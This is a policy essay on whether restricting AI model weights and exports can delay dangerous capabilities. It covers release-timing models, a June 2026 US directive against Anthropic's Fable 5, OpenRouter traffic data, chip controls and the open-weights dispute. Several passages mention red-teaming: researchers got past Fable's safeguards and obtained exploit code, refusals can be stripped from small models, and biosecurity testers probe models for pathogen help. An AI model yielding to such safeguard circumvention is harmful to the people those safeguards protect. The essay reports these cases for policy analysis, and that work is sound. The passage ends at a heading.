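Restriction delays the spread of a model only briefly if several independent developers who aren't bound by the rules can build the same model. Independence matters because a ministry that controls ten laboratories can stop all ten with one order. The cost formula implies that the group of capable developers will grow until it includes universities and well-funded criminals.

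Nobody can recall published weights, so the first release matters far more than later ones. On its own, this is a reason to be careful before publishing. Irreversibility makes restriction futile only when someone the rules don't cover is likely to publish anyway.

Enforcement gets harder as powerful AI gets cheaper to build, because inspectors have to watch smaller and smaller actors. If inspectors miss 5% of forbidden projects, they miss one on average when there are 20 and 500 when there are 10,000. To miss only one in 10,000, they would have to cut their miss rate to one five-hundredth of what it was while watching far more people.

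### Waiting for the first release

Suppose that K developers outside the rules already have a dangerous capability. Each publishes a model with that capability at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. A rate of 0.2 gives each developer an 18 percent chance of publishing within a year. Because the rates add up, the chance that nobody has published after t years is

S(t) = e^(−rKt)

The expected wait for the first release is the area under this curve, 1/(rK). With r = 0.2, it is 1/(0.2K) years.

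| Developers outside the rules | Expected wait | Chance of a release within a year | Extra wait if one of them agrees to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 months | 86% | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 1 year | 63% | 3 months |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 18% | No limit |

The last holdouts matter most. A government that wins over five of the ten developers doubles the expected wait from six months to a year. Winning over nine extends it to five years, and the ninth accounts for more than half of the increase. The last few developers can therefore demand the most in return for cooperating. A coalition that leaves out several developers willing to publish achieves little, however strict its own rules are.

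The five-year wait with one holdout also depends on nobody else catching up. If a second developer reaches the capability after a year and a third after two years, the chance of a release within three years rises from 45 to 70 percent.

Nobody has measured r for dangerous capabilities, and 0.2 a year describes a fairly hesitant developer. If developers' rates differ, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the rates, so one eager developer can shorten it more than many reluctant ones. A single developer publishing twice a year on average would give an expected wait of six months, the same as ten developers at 0.2. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November.

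### When developers move together

If all K developers always published or held back together, they would behave like one developer, and the expected wait would be five years whatever K was. If their decisions were only partly linked, the average wait could be misleading. Suppose five developers all have a rate of either 0.05 or 0.35, with equal probability, depending on the mood of the industry. The average rate is still 0.2, but the expected wait is four years at the lower rate and seven months at the higher one. That averages 2.3 years, compared with one year if each developer's rate were fixed at 0.2. Defenders who planned for 2.3 years would probably run out of time if the rate were the higher one.

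Chinese developers seem to influence each other. Moonshot kept its early models K1 and K1.5 closed and began publishing weights after DeepSeek released R1, according to Interconnects' *chinas top 19 open model labs*. Baidu had also kept its models closed but has since published some of its flagship models, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes.

Chinese developers also share a motive to publish their models' weights, because American chip limits leave them short of computing power. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let K3 spread by running on other companies' computers. Chip limits may therefore make Chinese developers more willing to publish, even while slowing their training.

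### How many developers are outside the rules

For an American restriction, K consists mostly of Chinese companies. Interconnects lists 19 Chinese laboratories that publish models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all open-weight and came from five different Chinese companies. Neither Moonshot nor Alibaba was among them. More companies are joining, and Osawa compares the newcomers to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

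Most of these companies are well behind the frontier, so K depends on the capability. K may be about four for something only the best open-weight models can do, and it could be all 19 for an older capability. With r = 0.2, the expected wait is 15 months if K is four and about three months if K is 19.

### Whether Chinese developers are holding back

In the spring of 2026, K seemed likely to shrink. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that Alibaba was offering Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. It attributed these decisions to the companies' need for revenue. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), compared with some $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Strategist's article, Moonshot's technicians said in May that the company's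 researchers favoured open release, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

By August several leading developers had done the opposite. Moonshot and Z.ai had published their strongest models. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed since starting the line in January 2025, but it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls this a strategic shift. Two days after China's leader, Xi Jinping, endorsed "open source and openness" in a speech on July 17, Alibaba had announced that Qwen3.8 would be open. The Strategist says the speech was probably the reason, but notes that the slogan dates from 2017 and is vague enough to let China withhold its best weights.

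Beijing could remove most of K with a single decision. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, since China already identifies and monitors people online, but he thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could.

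In the weeks before July 8, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, according to sources cited by The Straits Times. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed that developers only register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced technology to security reviews, and either withhold the most sensitive frontier models from the public or keep them inside China.

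The export controls that China drafted in October are milder. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would make a model's core technology restricted: at least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. However, the exemption for technology already in the public domain covers the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max but not ERNIE 5.0. The exemption could even reward developers for publishing, unless officials examine a model before its first publication.

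Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on November 4, while the government was still taking comments on the draft. On November 27 the Communist Party's newspaper praised the release in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026). For general ability, then, Chinese developers were at least as willing to publish models at the end of 2026 as at the start, and Alibaba was more willing.

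Hacking may be different. Moonshot weakened K3.1 Pro's offensive ability before publishing it, and the October draft would forbid exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. One weakened model isn't much evidence of a trend, and anyone can still get GLM-5.3, an open model that can write exploits. For the next level of hacking ability, though, K may be smaller than the number of companies that could reach it.

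### Less and less uranium

Even if China stopped every dangerous release, the capability would still get cheaper. Governments would then face the problem in Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium until anyone with enough land could be suspected of building one.

Toner concludes that indefinite nonproliferation would become more and more invasive and less and less effective. In her example, a government gets less safety even as it accepts more surveillance, because the number of people, events and materials to track grows too fast for inspectors to keep up. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem because real bombs never became that easy to make, but AI inspectors might face it within a couple of years of a capability's first appearance.

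The thought experiment applies less well to attacks that need more than a model. A terrorist with a better algorithm may still need a laboratory or dangerous materials, and a government can keep monitoring those after it has given up on monitoring computers.

### Relying on one barrier

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how trying to maintain failing restrictions could lead governments to claim more power. They consider chip export controls modest, but those controls don't keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because people can download open-weight models or pay for access to closed ones. A government determined to succeed would therefore have to restrict both, which would require licences and continuing authority over which models developers may release. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of such measures to specify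 their limits, including whether they would also stop AI researchers from moving between countries. If supporters can't answer, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for restrictions to keep growing.

They also worry that the barrier could fail suddenly, for instance after a breakthrough that makes training cheap. If the government had relied on scarcity and neglected to protect hospitals, power grids and schools, the damage would be greater than if the capability had spread gradually. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one against combining restriction with preparation, since a government can protect hospitals while it delays a model's release.

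Some of the history they cite doesn't support the fear of escalation. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the code of an encryption algorithm. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

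Governments can evidently give up such powers, though Kapoor and Narayanan mention that terrorism with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance. The encryption case is a good precedent for how hard software is to contain. It is a weaker guide to the harm of failing to contain AI, because encryption mainly protects people, while a model that writes exploits can be used for attack or defense.

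### What restriction can still achieve

None of this rules out a short delay. Toner supports limited efforts to delay a capability's wide availability, and she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two. They expect AI to advance so fast that they have little interest in what happens after that. Such a delay is much easier to defend than a permanent ban, if someone uses the adaptation buffer to build resilience.

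Supporters of restriction can also point out that few people own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. This protects against misuse of those models for a while, but hardly at all against misuse that a smaller model can support. Alibaba, for example, released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B alongside Qwen3.8-Max. The smaller model runs on a consumer's computer and scores about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on an index of general ability.

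Restriction remains much more practical at the frontier. As Toner says, chip controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. But the clusters that train the best models are few, expensive and hard to hide, so the conditions that make restriction futile mostly don't hold there. Some people argue that it would be enough to keep frontier models with responsible actors, who could use newer models to defend everyone against older ones. Toner thinks this can work in some cases and would include it as one part of a broader defence.

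An agreement between the United States and China could do more than any of these measures. If it cut the number of developers outside the rules from ten to one, the expected wait in the model would grow from six months to five years. As costs fell, companies in other countries would eventually add to that number, but defenders would still have much more time than the present lag gives them. Toner sees promise in chip features that would help each side verify the other's compliance, though she says they need much more technical work.

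The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as AsiaOne reports. None of these measures limits the publication of model weights. Chinese officials fear that Washington will use Mythos against China, and the head of a large Chinese security company has called for a Chinese equivalent. China would give up much less by agreeing not to publish the weights of such models than by agreeing not to build them, because it could still build its own Mythos, which it badly wants.

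## When restriction shifts development to less visible actors

Critics of American export policy often argue that it backfires, increasing the harm it targets rather than merely failing to prevent it. They say the US government has pushed users, engineers and chip buyers beyond its reach, so that dangerous AI spreads anyway and officials know less about it. This can happen, but the critics need to show that the restrictions made the harm worse, not just that some people got around them.

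### A test for backfire

Suppose a restriction stops an amount A of some risky activity, and each unit of that activity has a hazard of h. A share L of the activity reappears elsewhere, where each unit is w times as hazardous. The restriction removes a hazard of A × h and adds one of L × w × A × h, so

change in hazard = A × h × (L × w − 1)

A restriction increases the total hazard when L × w exceeds 1, where L is the share of activity that leaks and w is how many times as hazardous that activity becomes. If L is 0.4 and the displaced activity is twice as hazardous, the product is 0.8 and the restriction cuts the hazard by a fifth. If it is three times as hazardous, the product is 1.2 and the hazard grows by a fifth. The break-even value of w is 1/L, so if a tenth of the activity leaks, it has to become more than ten times as hazardous for the restriction to do net harm.

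A displaced user may end up with a model that has no safeguards or a host that keeps no records, which raises w. If the replacement is less capable, w falls, possibly below 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar comparison as one possible way to assess open-weight models, by estimating a model's *marginal risk*, the risk its release adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

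L should be measured among the people who might do harm, because they may switch models at a different rate from everyone else. Say 10,000 people lose access to a model and 4,000 of them switch to another, so L appears to be 0.4. If ten of the 10,000 are criminals and nine of them switch, L for the criminals is 0.9, and the restriction backfires on crime once w exceeds about 1.1.

### How activity moves

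When a model is restricted, users can switch to a foreign one. A programmer who sends requests through a marketplace such as OpenRouter can switch in minutes, but a bank that has built its software around one supplier may need months. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. The effect on safety depends on who runs the model, since nobody screens requests to a copy on a private server.

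Developers can also move or hide. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. An order that bars foreigners from a model may bar many of the engineers who built it and give them a reason to work elsewhere, though Graylin and Rosenwasser don't name anyone who left. Hiding is better documented. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up.

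Rivals can build independent supply chains, which takes years but is the hardest kind of displacement to reverse. A country with its own chip factories no longer has to fear that a foreign supplier will cut it off.

Finally, regulators can lose track of the work. Anthropic kept customers' data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed open-weight models on their own computers, where no company keeps such records. This activity can also fall below legal thresholds. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but someone can strip the refusals from a much smaller model with very little computing. A government that drives people to hide their work therefore also loses the information it needs to estimate L and w.

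### The directive of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable that got round its safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

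After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not single out foreign nationals, so it switched off both models worldwide. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

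The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a senior official who said Anthropic had been unwilling to address the government's concerns and had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the finding as minor. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers can check it. If Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted this kind of help could get it from another model, so w was about 1 for that use, or higher if the other model's developer watched its users less closely.

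On June 26 the government then approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so.

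The directive thus gave the government some influence over Anthropic's safeguards and gave government testers early access to the company's future models, but it gave the government no such influence over Z.ai.

### Marketing and measured use

Competitors quickly took advantage of the shutdown. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 on June 13, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. The company said in a social media post that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people" (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Its shares rose by more than 30 percent on the next trading day. On June 14 the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, promising in *Sakana Fugu* frontier capability "without the risk of export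 controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three announcements were responses to American policy. That policy explains at most their timing and slogans. Nobody could have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, and Sakana AI already had Fugu in beta testing by late April. Fugu was also vulnerable to export controls itself. It passes parts of a task to other companies' models, and at its launch Sakana had not yet added open models to the pool, so a broader American order could have cut off models that Fugu relied on.

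*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracks traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace, which comes closer to showing whether people switched than share prices or slogans do. The table groups its figures, which are percentages of all tokens that users sent to models on OpenRouter.

| Vendor | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
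| OpenAI and Google | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Everyone else | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Z.ai may have taken most of its new users from other Chinese companies, although the blog post concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to Z.ai. The five Chinese companies' combined share of the traffic fell from 67.6 percent in the week of the directive to 65.8 percent two weeks later, though some of the vendors in the last row could also be Chinese. Z.ai's rise is also smaller than it looks, because the same post counts about 63 billion tokens a day for its older model GLM-5.1 in early June, which is almost 2 percent of the traffic, not zero.

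Whether Anthropic lost traffic depends on the baseline week. At the end of June its weekly traffic was 5.63 trillion tokens, 5 percent less than in the week it launched Fable but about a fifth more than in the week before the launch. Many customers presumably went back to Opus 4.8, which the directive didn't affect.

Users also did not rush to Z.ai as soon as Fable disappeared. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the shutdown, GLM-5.1 received 50 billion tokens, slightly fewer than usual. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on the marketplace, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. A cheap new model might have drawn much of this traffic even without the directive. To separate the effect of the directive from that of the release, researchers would need to know how much traffic similar models gained when released in ordinary weeks.

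OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market because its users like to compare models. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12 percent of the marketplace's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Chinese models had also been gaining on OpenRouter for well over a year. Graylin and Rosenwasser put their share at less than 2 percent in late 2024 and at about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Forkast puts their share of all routed tokens at 46.4 percent, compared with 35.7 percent for American models. Price explains much of their appeal. Gordon reports that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

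In The Standard's *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic*, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao expects "partial routing, not overnight replacement" of American models. The June figures fit this prediction better than they fit a mass migration.

The more serious damage may be to trust. Some European lawmakers described the American government's power to shut off access as a "kill switch", and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Even a small lasting shift can outweigh what a short ban achieves. Suppose an 18-day ban stops all of some risky activity, and 5 percent of it then moves elsewhere for the rest of the year. The ban removes 18 days' worth of hazard. If the displaced activity is w times as hazardous as before, it adds 347 × 0.05 × (w − 1) days' worth over the remaining 347 days, which is more than 18 once w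 exceeds about 2. Nobody has measured how many users left for good, so the calculation gives a reason to worry about sudden orders but does not yet show that this one backfired.

### Whether chip controls made China self-sufficient

Graylin and Rosenwasser's larger example is the American limits on chip exports. They argue that Chinese developers are closer to the frontier after three years of escalating restrictions than they were before, and that the controls may have sped this up by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. Tom's Hardware says Z.ai purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, which, if true, would make the model an example of that self-sufficiency.

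But a country can become more self-sufficient while becoming weaker. Imagine that China makes 20 units of computing power and imports 80. Export controls cut imports to 20 units, and Chinese chipmakers, facing less foreign competition, raise their output to 30. The share made in China has risen from 20 to 60 percent, but the total has fallen from 100 units to 50. China has replaced 10 of the 60 units it lost, so L is one sixth. The controls would backfire only if a Chinese-made unit were more than six times as dangerous to the United States as an imported one. It might be somewhat more dangerous, because the United States couldn't cut off the supply of spare parts and new chips in a crisis.

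China's actual position looks similar so far. Huawei still makes far less computing power than Nvidia, and smuggling and foreign rentals fill only part of the gap. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research quoted by Gordon, calls the directive a great move for China but also says export controls are why Chinese companies aren't at the cutting edge. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls still impose costs and delays, particularly on advanced chipmaking equipment, but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

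Over time L could rise. If the 10 extra units of Chinese output doubled every year, they would exceed the 60 units of lost imports within three years. But those imports would also have grown, because Nvidia sells more and better chips each year. The controls make China stronger in the long run only if the extra domestic output grows faster than the imports would have.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare all the computing power Chinese developers can use, whether made in China, imported, rented or smuggled, with what they would have had without the controls. The narrowing gap between Chinese and American models is not enough evidence, because distillation and better algorithms would have narrowed it anyway, and Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with more chips.

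Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the export controls, but researchers could make partial comparisons. They could check whether Chinese output of the chips and machines that the controls cover has grown faster since 2022 than output of similar products that they don't cover. If it hasn't, the controls probably did little to spur the industry. Researchers could also compare Chinese developers that rent Nvidia chips abroad with those that rely on domestic chips. If scarcity leads developers to improve their algorithms faster, the second group should be making more rapid progress on them.

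Chinese companies lead in drones and battery chemistry and have reordered the electric car industry, according to Just Security. They did so largely without an American blockade to motivate them, which suggests that China might have built up its chip industry without export controls too. When the US government approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that the officials wanted to steer demand towards Chinese chips. Either the Chinese government would have pursued self-sufficiency regardless, which weakens the case that the controls backfired, or the controls strengthened its resolve so much that relaxing them no longer helps, which supports it.

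On present evidence, the controls have probably reduced China's total computing power while raising the share that it makes for itself. That result helps a government that wants to hold China back for a few years, but it may hurt one that wants to keep its influence over Chinese AI for decades.

### The open-weight paradox

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models without offering supervised alternatives pushes people towards unauthorised tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, and that poorer countries would suffer most. A 2024 study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Everyone else must depend on a foreign service or download models small enough to run on ordinary servers.

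Gomes's evidence that restriction increases danger is weak. The smuggling case proves that some chips got through, but at about $30,000 each, $160 million buys only 5,000 or so. A Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders found that 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the prohibitions were company rules about public chatbots, and the survey didn't measure how much use they prevented. Gomes also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face, but these accumulated while developers were free to publish, so they can't be a result of restricting open weights. His conclusion mentions customers moving to foreign AI services, but he presents no data on this.

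Gomes concedes that licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. His more useful point is that L depends on the alternatives available to people. If L is 0.4 and w is 3, the restriction backfires. But if a government offers subsidised access to a monitored cloud and half of the people who would have leaked use it instead, L falls to 0.2 and the restriction removes 40 percent of the hazard, provided the monitored users do no harm.

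Gomes would rather leave weights open and put safeguards into the chips that run them. One proposal, FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a processor that checks whether the owner is following agreed rules. Older chips without these features would stay in use for years. The plan could also push development onto other hardware, since Gomes acknowledges that a remote off-switch might deter even allied countries from buying such chips. Huawei would be willing to supply those countries instead.

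### Export rules and biosecurity testing

A rule can also backfire by hindering safety work, even if no dangerous activity moves elsewhere. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how this could happen when AI companies test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Testers try to get the model to design pathogens, write laboratory protocols and fill gaps in an attacker's knowledge. Their questions, the model's answers and the final report may all contain information subject to US export controls.

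Many of the best specialists are foreigners, and American law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. An American who shows a Canadian colleague a controlled test result in a Manhattan office may legally be exporting it to Canada. A licence can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. They can delay the model, use only American testers or risk prosecution.

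The obstacle is smaller for some information. The Commerce Department requires no licence to share certain biological technology with members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western-aligned participants that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's stricter rules cover agents designed or modified for military use, and their exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents. A separate Commerce Department rule forbids Americans from doing anything they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing shouldn't count as such assistance, but without official guidance some researchers may avoid testing.

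OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". The complaint is evidence that the controls are a nuisance, but Bloomfield and colleagues don't report that any company tested less because of them. They also find that the controls give developers a reason to test carefully before release, because a developer may be liable for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user.

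The problem is also fairly easy to fix without giving up the controls. The agencies could confirm that honest safety testing is legal, issue multi-year licences, and exempt approved organisations that vet their staff and keep records for inspection. The Fable directive had no such exemption and, as written, would have shut out Britain's AISI, which had helped test the model's safeguards before launch.

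### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to stop software from spreading abroad. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages, so for much of the 1990s American companies could generally export encryption products only if they used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a network of computers at the time to try them all. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many, far too many to try.

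Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and anyone could copy it. In 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. Gomes, citing a 2015 history, attributes the controls' failure to how easily people can copy code. For a careful foreign spy or criminal, L was probably close to 1. Messages encrypted with a foreign product were also at least as hard for American agencies to read as those encrypted with an American one, and perhaps harder, because the agencies had less influence over its maker. Against those users, the controls were futile and may have backfired slightly. But many ordinary users abroad kept the weak encryption that came with their software, so the agencies probably got some of the access they wanted for several years.

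The clearest harm came to light in 2015, when researchers discovered a flaw called FREAK that let attackers trick many browsers and websites into using weak export-grade keys. Programmers had left support for those keys in their software 15 years after the rules requiring them ended, so a policy meant to expose foreigners' messages left Americans' connections open to attack.

Gomes thinks model weights are more like encryption than like centrifuges. He is right about published weights. The comparison is weaker for unpublished weights, because a few skilled programmers could write strong encryption, while a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If a government cuts customers off from an unpublished frontier model, they have only a handful of other developers to turn to.

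## The case for open weights and its critics

In July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and much of the US AI industry objected. The companies' open letter sets out the main arguments for publishing weights. Anthropic refused to sign it and disputed two of those arguments.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The model came close enough to the American frontier in general ability to alarm Washington. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The year before, officials had considered several ways to discourage their use, including putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. They had also considered letting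 American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

On July 22, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. A Moonshot executive denied the accusation. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt (2026) points out that Fable had been available only briefly. In a post shared by onusoz (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also doubts that distillation explains K3's performance. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects thinks distillation contributed little at most.

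The letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", came out on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. On Monday, July 27, Moonshot published K3's weights and Amodei published Anthropic's reply. By August 3, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic had not signed.

The signatories mostly got their way. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting, says the administration backed off after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. The administration's August framework for checking closed models before release explicitly exempts published open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November officials were discussing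 a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls this a "name and shame" campaign.

### Who stood to gain

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on those chips. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI but rents out computers that run other developers' models, so open weights protect it from relying on one supplier. Meta has long given models away, which makes it harder for closed rivals to charge for theirs.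 The investment firms that signed, such as Andreessen Horowitz, fund start-ups that can't afford to train large models. DoorDash, a later signatory, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. Lambert's Interconnects AI also signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic make most of their money from closed models, and when the letter appeared both were preparing to go public at valuations approaching $1 trillion. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that both privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic lobbied against particular Chinese developers but not against open weights in general.

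### Access, competition and control

The signatories first argue on economic grounds that open weights let a start-up, university or hospital build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Amodei agrees, and companies are already building on open models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen and runs it on its own computers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face.

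However, Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that a model that is free to download still costs money to run. Ball found that K3 used a lot of tokens and wasn't sure it was cheap to run. The letter also recommends using efficient, specialised models for most work and keeping frontier-scale ones for problems that need them. If companies follow that advice, a rule that delayed only the few most capable open-weight models would preserve most of the economic benefit. The economic argument is therefore much stronger against a general ban than against testing the most capable models.

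Open weights also increase competition. Several cloud companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete on price, and closed developers have to offer something better. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is a difficulty for Washington. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees say that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that new licences already require some large customers to negotiate separate terms.

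In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Kristian Stout (2026) of the International Center for Law and Economics doubts that giving models away could work as predatory pricing. A company that sells below cost has to raise prices later to recover its losses, and Stout finds it hard to see how a developer could do that after publishing the weights. He is right about copies that customers already have. But a developer can charge for the next version or keep it closed, and customers who have built their products around its models may pay rather than switch. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would add competition.

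The third argument is that customers gain control. They can keep their data in-house, adapt the model and decide where it runs. The Fable shutdown in June showed why this matters, since nobody could have switched off a copy on a customer's own computers. But customers can control only what they know about, and they may never learn the origin of a model that someone has downloaded, adapted, renamed and built into another product. Masnick answers that users can retrain a model to remove any influence from the Chinese government. That works for slanted answers, which are easy to notice, but a fault that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to remove because the user first has to find it.

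### Outside scrutiny and open-source software

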